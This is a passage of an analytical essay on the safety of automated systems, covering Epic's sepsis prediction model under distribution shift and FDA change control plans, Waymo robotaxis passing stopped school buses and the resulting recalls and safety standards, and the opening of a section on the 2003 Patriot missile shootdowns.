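Version 1 also used antibiotics as a predictor, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered them could raise the patient's score. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which discrimination fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when researchers counted only predictions made before treatment. HealthITAnalytics reports that accuracy was about 53 per cent before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist on that research team, suspects that some of the model's inputs encode clinicians' own suspicions. *When the algorithm passes the test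 but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) treats this as established. The results fit that explanation, but early sepsis may also be harder to detect, and a fall in accuracy can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Even a well-defined measurement may not carry over to another hospital. Medical researchers usually call distribution shift "dataset shift". *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* defines it as a difference in the joint probability distribution of the inputs x and the outcome y. This distribution can be split in two ways:

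P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

Here P(y | x) is the probability of the outcome for a patient with given inputs, and P(x | y) is the probability of the inputs for a patient with a given outcome. Different parts of the formula can change.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but a given set of inputs still implies the same risk. Mirugwe describes software that finds diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Its sensitivity was 87 per cent in validation but only 60 to 80 per cent in public clinics in northern India, where its specificity fell as low as 14 per cent. This was partly because the clinics' cameras took poorer pictures.

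In label shift, the disease becomes more or less common, but patients who have it look the same as before. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found that sepsis occurred in 2.2 per cent of hospital visits at one American health system and 7.1 per cent at another. The same alarm, with Michigan's sensitivity and specificity at both, would be right about once in 24 alerts at the first system and once in 8 at the second.

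Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), so the same inputs imply a different risk. For example, a heart disease formula fitted to data from before statins became common will tend to overestimate the risk of patients who now take them.

Hospitals often differ in several of these ways at once. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that version 1 performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, which also had more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. If only the prevalence of sepsis had differed, a larger share of alerts would have been correct in those hospitals, and the model's discrimination would have been the same.

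The kind of shift also affects how soon a hospital can notice it. A hospital can detect a change in the inputs on the day it happens, for instance by tracking average temperatures or the make of a scanner. But it can't discover that the same inputs now mean something different until it learns what happened to the patients.

### More alerts from fewer patients

COVID-19 changed hospitals in all three ways within a few weeks. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts that version 1 would produce at a threshold of 6, with no more than one per patient per day. They lined up the hospitals by the date of each one's first COVID-19 case:

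| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first and third rows, the number of patients fell by 35 per cent and alerts rose by 43 per cent. Nurses at the University of Michigan reported too many alerts, and the hospital switched the alarm off in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

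Researchers disagree about how badly the alarm had failed. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues call the alerts spurious and say the pandemic had fundamentally changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be concept shift. Their view is informed, since one of them chaired the Michigan committee that made the decision, but their letter gives no measurement of accuracy.

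Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy either. They point out that hospitals had cancelled routine operations, which left sicker patients who were more likely to trigger an alert. This can explain only part of the change. Even if none of the patients who stayed away would have triggered an alert, the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would give a share of 14 per cent, not 21. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker than usual or ill in a different way. Many of them may have been in danger, but the hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis, so even a correct alert could have led staff to the wrong routine.

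The model was the same in April as in January, so a regulator could not have prevented the problem by freezing it. Nurses noticed the problem, and a committee had the authority to act on their reports. Michigan later turned the alarm back on and used version 1 until it switched to version 2.

### How version 2 performs

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It combines many decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. To counter distribution shift, a hospital can also train it on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, according to Epic, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

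Three studies from 2026 tested version 2 against the same broad definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, which is based on failing organs around the time of a suspected infection. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested Epic's general version, and the other two studies tested versions trained locally. In the two silent tests, the software calculated scores but did not show them to staff.

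| Study | Setting | Discrimination | Cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | Four health systems, in use | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Mass General Brigham, silent | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Tufts Medicine, silent | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The newer model did better than version 1 in all four health systems. On the same patients, version 1 had a discrimination of 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7 to 14 per cent of its alerts were right. The newer model also seems to depend less on what doctors already suspect. At Mass General Brigham, its discrimination did not fall when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors ordered blood cultures or antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 for predictions made before the first lactic acid test, which doctors also order when they suspect sepsis.

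The results still don't transfer easily between hospitals. To catch 60 per cent of cases, one of the four health systems needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get very different results. Discrimination also varied with the definition of sepsis, from 0.85 to 0.94 across three common definitions at Mass General Brigham. The study of the four systems left out patients who met the definition within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available, because the model is unreliable for them. These patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

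Figures like those in the table also make the alarm look better than it does to staff, because they are based on one score per hospital stay, usually the highest, while the software produces a new score every 15 minutes. Tuttle and colleagues therefore also checked hour by hour whether the scores predicted sepsis within the next eight hours. Discrimination fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and false alerts for each correct one rose from 6 to 24. Their paper is a preprint, and a locally trained model might have done better. In the four health systems, a similar analysis with a 12-hour limit found discrimination of 0.75 to 0.85, but staff would still have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case.

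None of these studies shows that version 2 saves lives. Dutta and colleagues found one study of version 1 in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44 per cent after the alarm was introduced, but they warn that the hospital may simply have started recording milder cases. Sepsis alarms in general have more support. The meta-analysis *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* links them to a 19 per cent lower risk of death, which makes it harder to argue that hospitals should do without them.

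### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less carefully, or not at all, to an alarm that is often wrong. Even a diligent nurse may develop it. If one alert in eight is right, a nurse who dismisses every alert will be correct seven times out of eight and have more time for other patients, but ignoring the one correct alert can harm the patient who has sepsis. The opposite error, automation bias, would lead staff to treat patients who do not have sepsis.

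Ignoring an alert can also be stressful. MedCity News quoted a remark about moral distress among nurses who wondered, each time a warning appeared, whether they were failing the patient.

Hospitals commonly mute the alarm for some hours after each alert. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend this and calculate that muting for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, though it wouldn't make the remaining ones more accurate. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the alarm's discrimination fell from 0.62 to 0.53, hardly better than guessing. Patients who later develop sepsis often trigger a false alert early in their stay, and the mute can then block a later, correct one.

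A safety analysis that relies on the alarm to catch cases therefore has to include the threshold, the muting rule and the staff's response. A hospital can change any of these without changing the model.

### When treatment changes the evidence

When a sepsis alarm works, it changes the records people use to judge it. Suppose it flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would become seriously ill without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 20 of the illnesses. Only 10 patients become seriously ill, so the records make 20 correct alerts look like false alarms. If the developer retrains the model on these records, the next version will underestimate the risk to similar patients and may fail to flag them.

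*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* describes a simulation of this effect with a published hospital model. The researchers assumed that doctors would treat some of the flagged patients who had originally gone untreated, and that treatment would prevent some of the bad outcomes. As they raised these two proportions, the model's measured performance dropped significantly, even though its predictions stayed the same. A hospital that concluded from the drop that the model had become worse might abandon a useful alarm.

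The bias can also be in the opposite direction. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection if a doctor orders both a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders, so the patient may meet the definition partly because of the alert. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after version 2 arrived, which is reassuring, but the hospitals were already using version 1's alerts.

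Silent running avoids both biases, but the four health systems could not do it because they relied on the alarm for patient care. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* recommends another remedy, which is to predict what would happen to a patient under a specified treatment, including no treatment. Ideally, the data would come from randomised trials. With ordinary records, researchers have to adjust for all the reasons doctors treated some patients and not others, some of which are never recorded.

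### Doctors without their assistant

When Michigan switched off its alarm, the staff had to recognise sepsis unaided. This fallback depends on their skills, which working with AI may weaken.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared only examinations done without the software, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

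A fall of 6 points is large enough to matter to patients, but the study doesn't prove that the software caused it. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the centres' workload. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those with AI, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The 19 doctors were all highly experienced, so the result may not apply to beginners, who could lose skill faster or never acquire it. Three months is also too short to show whether the effect lasts. And searching a live picture is different from responding to a sepsis score, so we can't use the size of the fall to estimate how a sepsis alarm would affect nurses' skills.

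### Approving updates in advance

When a model no longer fits a hospital's patients, its developer will want to retrain it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, normally requires a new application before a manufacturer makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since that could take months for every round of retraining, the FDA also accepts a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes in its original application and can make them without applying again if the FDA authorises the plan.

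The FDA's guidance divides a plan into three parts. The right-hand column shows what each might contain for an imaginary sepsis alarm:

| Part | What it contains | Imaginary example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes, and whether they apply everywhere or at particular sites | Retrain once a year on each hospital's patients, with the same inputs and purpose |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each update | Test on recent patients kept out of training, and release only if the update catches at least 60% of cases and at least 20% of alerts are right |
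| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, alone and together, and how the protocol controls the risks | Retraining may help most patients but harm a small group, so test cancer patients separately |

Advance approval is defensible because of its limits. The device must keep its intended use, an update that fails its tests can't be released under the plan, and a change outside the plan may need a new application. The FDA is in effect approving a procedure and a set of acceptable results, whereas an aviation authority that insists on a frozen model approves one set of weights.

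The plan's weakness is that it governs changes to the model. In April 2020 the hospital changed while the model stayed the same, so a manufacturer could have complied with the hypothetical plan even as the alerts multiplied. A plan can include monitoring, but someone still has to decide what counts as a harmful change and who will switch the alarm off.

Retraining would not have helped quickly either. Michigan acted within four weeks of its first COVID-19 patient, when it had few completed cases for retraining a model on how fever now related to sepsis. Later data would have included the effects of treatment, which can distort both the retraining and the test an update must pass. A plan that let the manufacturer raise the threshold would have reduced the alerts at once, but the system would have missed more real cases.

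Manufacturers had begun to use such plans before they were written into law. In February 2020 the FDA authorised software that guides users through a heart ultrasound, along with a plan for future changes to it. Congress gave the agency explicit authority over the plans in December 2022, and the FDA completed its guidance for AI devices two years later. Mirugwe cites a count of 950 AI-enabled devices authorised by November 2024, most of which have no plan. Sixty of the devices had been recalled, and 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

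A plan also helps only if the FDA reviews the product. Epic released both versions of its sepsis model without FDA authorisation, and left the choice of threshold and most of the checking to its customers. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how manufacturers and hospitals should measure the performance of AI devices in use and detect when it changes. Hospitals are currently responsible for that work on sepsis alarms, but Wong, Currey and colleagues note that hospitals commonly adopt these tools without validating them on their own patients.

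## Robotaxis and stopped school buses

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In the autumn of 2025, its cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. All 50 states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm (a sign that swings out from the bus's side), according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Waymo updated its software and said it had dealt with the problem, but the violations continued. In one of these, the car stopped correctly but then drove on because a human adviser gave it a wrong answer.

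No federal authority had approved the cars' driving before they carried passengers, just as the FDA had not reviewed the sepsis alarm. American law lets the manufacturer judge whether its cars drive safely enough, and the regulator can correct that judgement later.

### Certified by the maker, corrected by recall

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 gave the US government power to set safety standards for vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) now writes them, and each manufacturer certifies that its vehicles comply. NHTSA tests some vehicles after they go on sale but, unlike an aviation authority, does not approve designs beforehand.

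This arrangement suits brakes and seat belts. The standards describe tests with measurable results, so a manufacturer can run them and the regulator can repeat them on a car from a showroom. Manufacturers can sell new models without waiting for an official's approval, and they remain responsible if their certification is wrong. But no federal standard tests whether a car obeys traffic laws, because the standards were developed for cars with licensed human drivers. Waymo therefore didn't have to pass a federal driving test, though some states require permits for driverless cars.

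If a vehicle has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety, the manufacturer must recall it by reporting the defect to NHTSA and repairing it free of charge. NHTSA can investigate and, if necessary, order a recall. The procedure works well when a mechanic can replace a cracked part with a sound one. A recall of driving software replaces one version of a program with another, and the regulator still needs to find out whether the new version is sound.

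### A rule about giving way

The federal inquiry began with a news report. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A Waymo car with no safety operator on board approached the right side of a stopped bus from a side street, stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down the length of its left side. On the way it passed the crossing arm, a barrier that swings out from the front of the bus, and came close to children who were getting off. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week at the time, and NHTSA thought there had very likely been other cases.

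Waymo later explained the fault in a filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had features to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles, a group that includes school buses. On 20 August Waymo released a version with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. The two combined badly:

1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus.
2. The new method led the software to conclude that the car might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.
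3. The software gave priority to getting out of the way.
4. The car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its arm was still out.

The older features had not produced this behaviour with the previous prediction method. The timing was also unlucky, because the release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, after schools had reopened, and cars in any summer trial on public roads would have met few school buses.

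Waymo's own monitoring picked up the earliest known case, also on 22 September. In October its engineers found the cause while they were investigating a rise in the rate at which cars passed extended stop arms. A rise implies that cars had sometimes passed them before, so the fault was probably not the only cause. The main events then followed quickly:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation |
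| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides to send out a fix ahead of the normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected cars |
| 20 November | Austin's school district, which has counted 19 violations, asks Waymo to stop driving at school hours |
| 1 December | The district counts a 20th |
| 3 December | NHTSA sends Waymo detailed questions |
| 10 December | Waymo files recall 25E084, covering 3,067 cars |
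| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Waymo cars pass two more Austin school buses |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 cars |

Waymo filed the recall 23 days after it had finished the repair, and no car had to go to a garage. NHTSA had pressed for a filing. On 24 November, the head of its defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving during the hours Austin had named, and whether it had a fix and would file a recall for it (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

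Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. At least seven of Austin's 19 violations therefore either had another cause or did not lead to a citation that Waymo linked to the fault. The fix addressed one cause of passing stopped school buses, while the school district wanted the cars to stop passing them altogether.

### The encounter of 12 January 2026

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but does not regulate, used video to reconstruct one of the later violations. Its account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), is preliminary, and the board has not yet decided the probable cause.

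At about 7:55 a.m., a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. The street has two through-lanes in each direction, a turning lane and no central divider. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry. The bus had its red lights on and both stop arms out.

1. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped. It was the first vehicle to do so.
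2. Three cars travelling in the same direction as the bus overtook it in the next lane.
3. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth car passed the bus, in the lane to the right of the Waymo car.
5. The worker answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus, whose arms were still out, and a car behind it followed.

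Six vehicles passed the bus during this one stop, and five of them had human drivers. Nobody was hurt.

The November fix probably could not have prevented this. It prioritizes staying put for a school bus with active signals over getting out of the way, so it helps only if the software classifies the signals as active, and the worker had answered that they were not.

Safety engineers usually add a person to catch the machine's mistakes, but here the car responded safely until the worker's answer led it to act unsafely. Four drivers had already passed the bus by the time the worker replied, which may have made it seem that the bus was not loading. That is a guess, since the NTSB has not said what the worker saw.

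### What a safety case must claim about the remote worker

Waymo classes its system as SAE International's Level 4, which means the vehicle does all the driving within stated conditions and nobody has to take over. SAE defines remote assistance as information or advice from a person elsewhere. By these definitions, the worker in Michigan was not the driver. But the worker's one-word answer determined whether the car waited or proceeded, so a safety case that left out the worker would omit part of the decision-making.

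The case would need at least four claims:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| **View:** the worker can see the lights and arms | Tests with the actual video feed, in glare, rain and darkness, and with traffic passing in front of the bus. A still picture may catch a flashing light while it is off |
| **Time:** the worker has long enough to decide, and the answer is still true when the car moves | Response times, the delay in the video link, and a check that the car looks again before it moves |
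| **Workload:** the worker can give each question proper attention | Questions per hour, cars per worker, length of shifts, and error rates at the busiest times |
| **Error rate:** wrong answers are rare enough | Results for buses whose signals really were active, since a wrong "no" is the dangerous mistake |

The last claim is demanding, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that each school day a fleet's cars ask workers about 50 of the school buses with active signals that they meet. That makes 9,000 questions in a school year of 180 days. If workers wrongly answer "no" 2 per cent of the time, a car will drive past a loading bus once every school day on average. Limiting this to one case a year requires an error rate of 1 in 9,000. Demonstrating that rate with 95 per cent confidence would take about 27,000 correct answers in a row, or three school years of questions.

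Waymo could send each question to two workers and let the car move only if both answer "no". If each is wrong 2 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 1 case out of 2,500, or between three and four times a year. But two people looking at the same poor picture will tend to make the same mistake, as separately written programs do. Waymo could also reduce the risk by keeping the car stationary whenever its own software still detects a stop arm, whatever the worker says. Some cars would then wait behind parked buses for no reason and hold up traffic, but a wrong "no" could do much more harm.

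NHTSA raised this question before the January incident. In its letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it asked for the criteria by which the software or a remote worker decides that a car may proceed past a stopped school bus. It also asked how Waymo designs changes to the workers' interface, and requested video of any remote assistance in the incidents. Waymo had until 20 January to reply, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The car on East Oltorf Street drove past the bus eight days before that deadline.

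### The operational design domain

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work. According to NHTSA's letter, it can include limits on geography and time of day. If a system can't handle a situation, the developer can either improve the system or exclude that situation from the domain.

Austin's school district asked Waymo to stay off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). A Waymo car had passed one of the district's buses while a student was still in the road. In a letter quoted by GovTech, the district said the software updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required". Waymo would not suspend service and said its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall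 to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

The hours add up to more than a third of the day and include both rush hours, so complying with the request would have been expensive. It would also have kept the Waymo car off East Oltorf Street at 7:55 on 12 January.

Waymo has narrowed its cars' operating domain in response to other faults. According to an NHTSA recall notice, its software let cars slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, so the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy. After problems with construction zones on freeways, it restricted freeway driving until it could find the causes. Its filing with NHTSA shows that it began updating the software on 16 June 2026 and began to resume freeway driving nine days later. In both cases Waymo restricted driving before the final repair, whereas with the school buses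 it relied on the repair alone.

In Waymo's favour, school buses are harder to avoid than freeways or floods. A map shows where the freeways are and a forecast gives warning of floods, but a school bus can turn up on almost any street. Restricting the hours of service would prevent most encounters, but it would also rule out many journeys that would have met no bus. A narrower rule, such as avoiding known bus stops at pick-up times, would rule out fewer journeys but prevent fewer encounters.

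The case also shows a limit of the operating domain as a safeguard, because a vehicle can fail inside its domain as well as by leaving it undetected, which engineers often worry about. A yellow bus on a dry city street on a clear school morning is a very ordinary scene in American driving, so a detector for unfamiliar conditions would have had nothing to flag.

### ISO 21448: harm without a malfunction

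ISO 26262, a well-established standard, covers harm caused by malfunctioning electronics in a car. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that occurs when nothing has malfunctioned. It calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency: either the specification of what the system should do is inadequate, or a part such as a camera or a recognition program does not perform well enough. The weakness leads to dangerous behaviour in a particular situation, called the triggering condition.

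The standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers analyse and test the system to find unknown hazardous situations, then change the design to make the known ones acceptably safe. Both groups of hazardous situations should shrink until the remaining risk is reasonable.

The August 2025 fault fits this scheme closely. The software applied a sensible rule about giving way where another rule should have overridden it, so the specification was inadequate, even though no sensor failed and no program crashed. The triggering condition was a stopped school bus combined with a prediction that the car was in its way. This was an unknown hazardous situation until September. Waymo's investigation in October made it a known one, and the fix was supposed to make it safe.

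The encounter of 12 January is harder to classify. If the software needed help to recognise flashing lights and two extended arms in clear daylight, its recognition may have been insufficient, although Waymo could also have programmed the car to ask for routine confirmation. A remote worker then gave the wrong answer. ISO 21448 covers human behaviour mainly as foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road because the car seems to be driving well, and a worker who misjudges a picture does not fit that description. An engineer could interpret the standard broadly enough to include such errors, but would first have to treat the worker as part of the system.

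Developers also can't tell from the standard when they have found enough of the unknown situations. Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025, but the dangerous combination did not exist until August, when the company changed its software.

### UL 4600: a safety case that field data can overturn

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, calls for the developer of an autonomous vehicle to produce a complete safety case and have an independent assessor check it. The standard lists subjects that the safety case has to address, but doesn't prescribe a design or a test. US law does not require manufacturers to follow either UL 4600 or ISO 21448.

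Its most useful idea for this case is the safety performance indicator, a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. The claim might be that cars stay stopped until a school bus retracts its arm, and the indicator the number of violations per 10,000 encounters. If the indicator crosses the threshold, the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt. The developer then has to fix the safety case as well as the software.

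Waymo did part of this well. Its monitoring recorded the 22 September event even though no police officer or school had issued a citation, and its engineers noticed that the rate was rising. There were no crashes, so a company that waited for them would not have noticed the problem.

UL 4600 would also have required re-examining related claims. Once the company learned that cars were leaving stopped buses too early, the obvious next step was to list every way a stopped car can start moving again, including in response to a remote worker's answer. The public filings don't contain Waymo's safety case, so the company may have done this. If so, it did not prevent the January violation. The standard also leaves a large gap because it lets the developer choose the thresholds. It sets no limit on how many stopped buses a fleet may pass before it has to stay off the road at school hours.

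### Why the fix was hard to verify

Waymo reports that it validated the fix before installing it, but does not describe how. One common method is to replay recorded encounters with the new software. This shows whether the car now stays stopped when the old version would have moved. Once the new version acts differently, the recording can't show what would happen next, because the other road users in it are reacting to the old version. A simulator has to generate new reactions from its own model of how people drive, and the original problem was partly a flaw in predicting other road users.

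Driving software commonly learns such predictions from recorded traffic. Waymo does not say in its report which parts of its system are learned, but if the prediction method was, engineers could not read through it and list the situations in which it would wrongly conclude that the car was blocking a bus. They could add a rule that overrides the conclusion, as the fix seems to do. The override still depends on recognising the bus and its signals, and each later release may change how well the software does that. In the August release, an improvement to one part of the software had made an old, harmless feature dangerous.

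There was little early evidence from the road on whether the fix worked. Austin counted 19 violations in roughly the first 13 weeks of the school year, or about three every two weeks. Between its letter of 20 November and 1 December, it counted one more. Even if the fix had done nothing, there would have been about a one-in-three chance of seeing no more than one violation in that period. The period also included Thanksgiving, which makes the evidence weaker still. Yet by 10 December Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, had told KSAT that the updates had made the cars better than human drivers in this respect. He may have had good internal data for that claim, but the public record could not support it.

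### The recall query of November 2026

NHTSA closed its first inquiry in November 2026 and opened a recall query, which it uses to examine whether a remedy worked. In the filing, NHTSA reports "a large number of reported incidents" and says that most of those identified in the earlier inquiry happened after 17 November 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo's own count and the total are confidential. The filing lists eight citations from Austin's school district, and it is unclear why, since the district had counted 20. NHTSA has not found that the fix failed, and wants to establish what caused the later incidents.

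The fix may have helped a good deal even though most of the incidents came after it, because the period after the fix was much longer. The faulty version was in wide use for about nine weeks, whereas nearly a year passed between the fix and the query, including perhaps 36 weeks of school. Suppose that cars passed 20 buses in the nine weeks and that the fix then halved the rate. Cars would pass 40 more in the next 36 weeks of school, two thirds of the total. But a majority of incidents after the fix is very hard to reconcile with Waymo's claim to Austin that the fix had solved the problem.

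Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny could not check the claim. If true, it is better evidence than anything available in December. At Austin's early pace of 20 citations in about 15 weeks, Waymo would have received about 27 in the roughly 20 school weeks from April to early November, and chance alone would almost never reduce that to zero.

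Citations are an imperfect measure because they require a bus with a camera and someone to review the recording, and Austin may have changed how it issues them. Even so, something probably improved. It might have been the software, the instructions to remote workers, the streets the cars used, or a combination, and NHTSA needs to know which. An improvement from better-trained workers could disappear when the company hires new ones. Waymo also told reporters that it favours further discussion of how recalls should work for driving software that companies keep updating, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. That position is reasonable because a recall records a single remedy on a single date, and this remedy was already several versions old when NHTSA began to examine it.

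### Crash rates and school buses

Waymo's broader defence is that its cars crash much less than people do. In December 2025 it claimed 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer with injured pedestrians than human drivers in the same cities. NPR notes that analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer. A peer-reviewed comparison by Waymo researchers, Kusano and colleagues, in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver and also found 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo has an interest in the result, but the difference is too large to dismiss, and it is a strong argument against taking the cars off the road altogether.

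Waymo's overall record on pedestrian injuries is very weak evidence of how safe its cars are around school buses. Suppose human drivers injure pedestrians in 100 crashes over some distance, one of them at a stopped school bus, and Waymo's cars do so in 8 crashes over the same distance. If the cars were five times as dangerous as human drivers at school buses, that would add about five crashes, for a total of 13. Waymo could still truthfully report 87 per cent fewer of these crashes than human drivers.

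Waymo also points out that the cars' sensors were still scanning for pedestrians as they passed the buses, and that none of the violations linked to the fault led to a collision. The first point has some force, since a distracted human driver who misses a stop arm may also miss a child. The second is weaker because the sample is small. Austin and Atlanta together had counted 26 violations by early December. If none of them caused a collision, the collision risk per violation could still, with 95 per cent confidence, be as high as 11 per cent.

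Sensors also can't detect a child hidden behind a bus. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, according to NHTSA. The car was travelling at 17 miles per hour and braked, and the child had minor injuries, Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports. The crash is the subject of a separate inquiry and did not involve a school bus. At 17 miles per hour even hard braking takes about four metres, so no driver, human or automatic, can brake in time to avoid a child who steps out closer than that. The law requires traffic to stay stopped around a school bus so that children's safety does not depend on a driver reacting in time.

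Robotaxis are most fairly compared with human drivers on the same task. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses, and the five drivers on East Oltorf Street suggest that this is common. But those drivers made separate decisions, whereas a single software release gave more than 3,000 Waymo cars the same fault within weeks. The company could also correct all of the cars in 12 days, faster than any campaign could change how people drive.

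A proper comparison would need both the number of violations and the number of stopped school buses the cars had encountered. NHTSA asked Waymo for both figures in December 2025. In its public filing of November 2026, Waymo withheld the number of violations and, according to Bot Mutiny, gave no figure for the number of buses.

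## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

The Waymo car stood still until the remote worker in Michigan answered a question, but a soldier who supervises a weapon may have to decide while a missile seems to be flying towards him. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard.

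The Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptor missiles at them. Its software followed rules that engineers had written and had no learned components. Trained soldiers supervised it and had the authority to stop it. The shootdowns therefore test the claim that a human supervisor makes a weapon safe, without the complication of a component that nobody can inspect.

### How automatic fire became the default

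A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a truck-mounted control cabin where two soldiers sit at screens. The software identifies each object from its flight path, speed and reply to an identification signal. In semi-automatic mode, a soldier must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless a soldier stops it.

John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years when he wrote *Patriot Wars* (2017). He reports that Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system of the early 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where misidentification is much more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

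The Gulf War of 1991 changed the Army's mind about automatic mode. Crews switched to it against Iraqi Scud missiles because a ballistic missile leaves too little time for a person to handle every step, and the Army was proud of the results. In a 1992 paper, Hawley warned without success against relying on the mode. By 2002, official guidance made automatic engagement the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

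### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, two Tornados were returning to their base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent, at about 17,900 feet, when a Patriot missile hit it. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the board of inquiry's findings.

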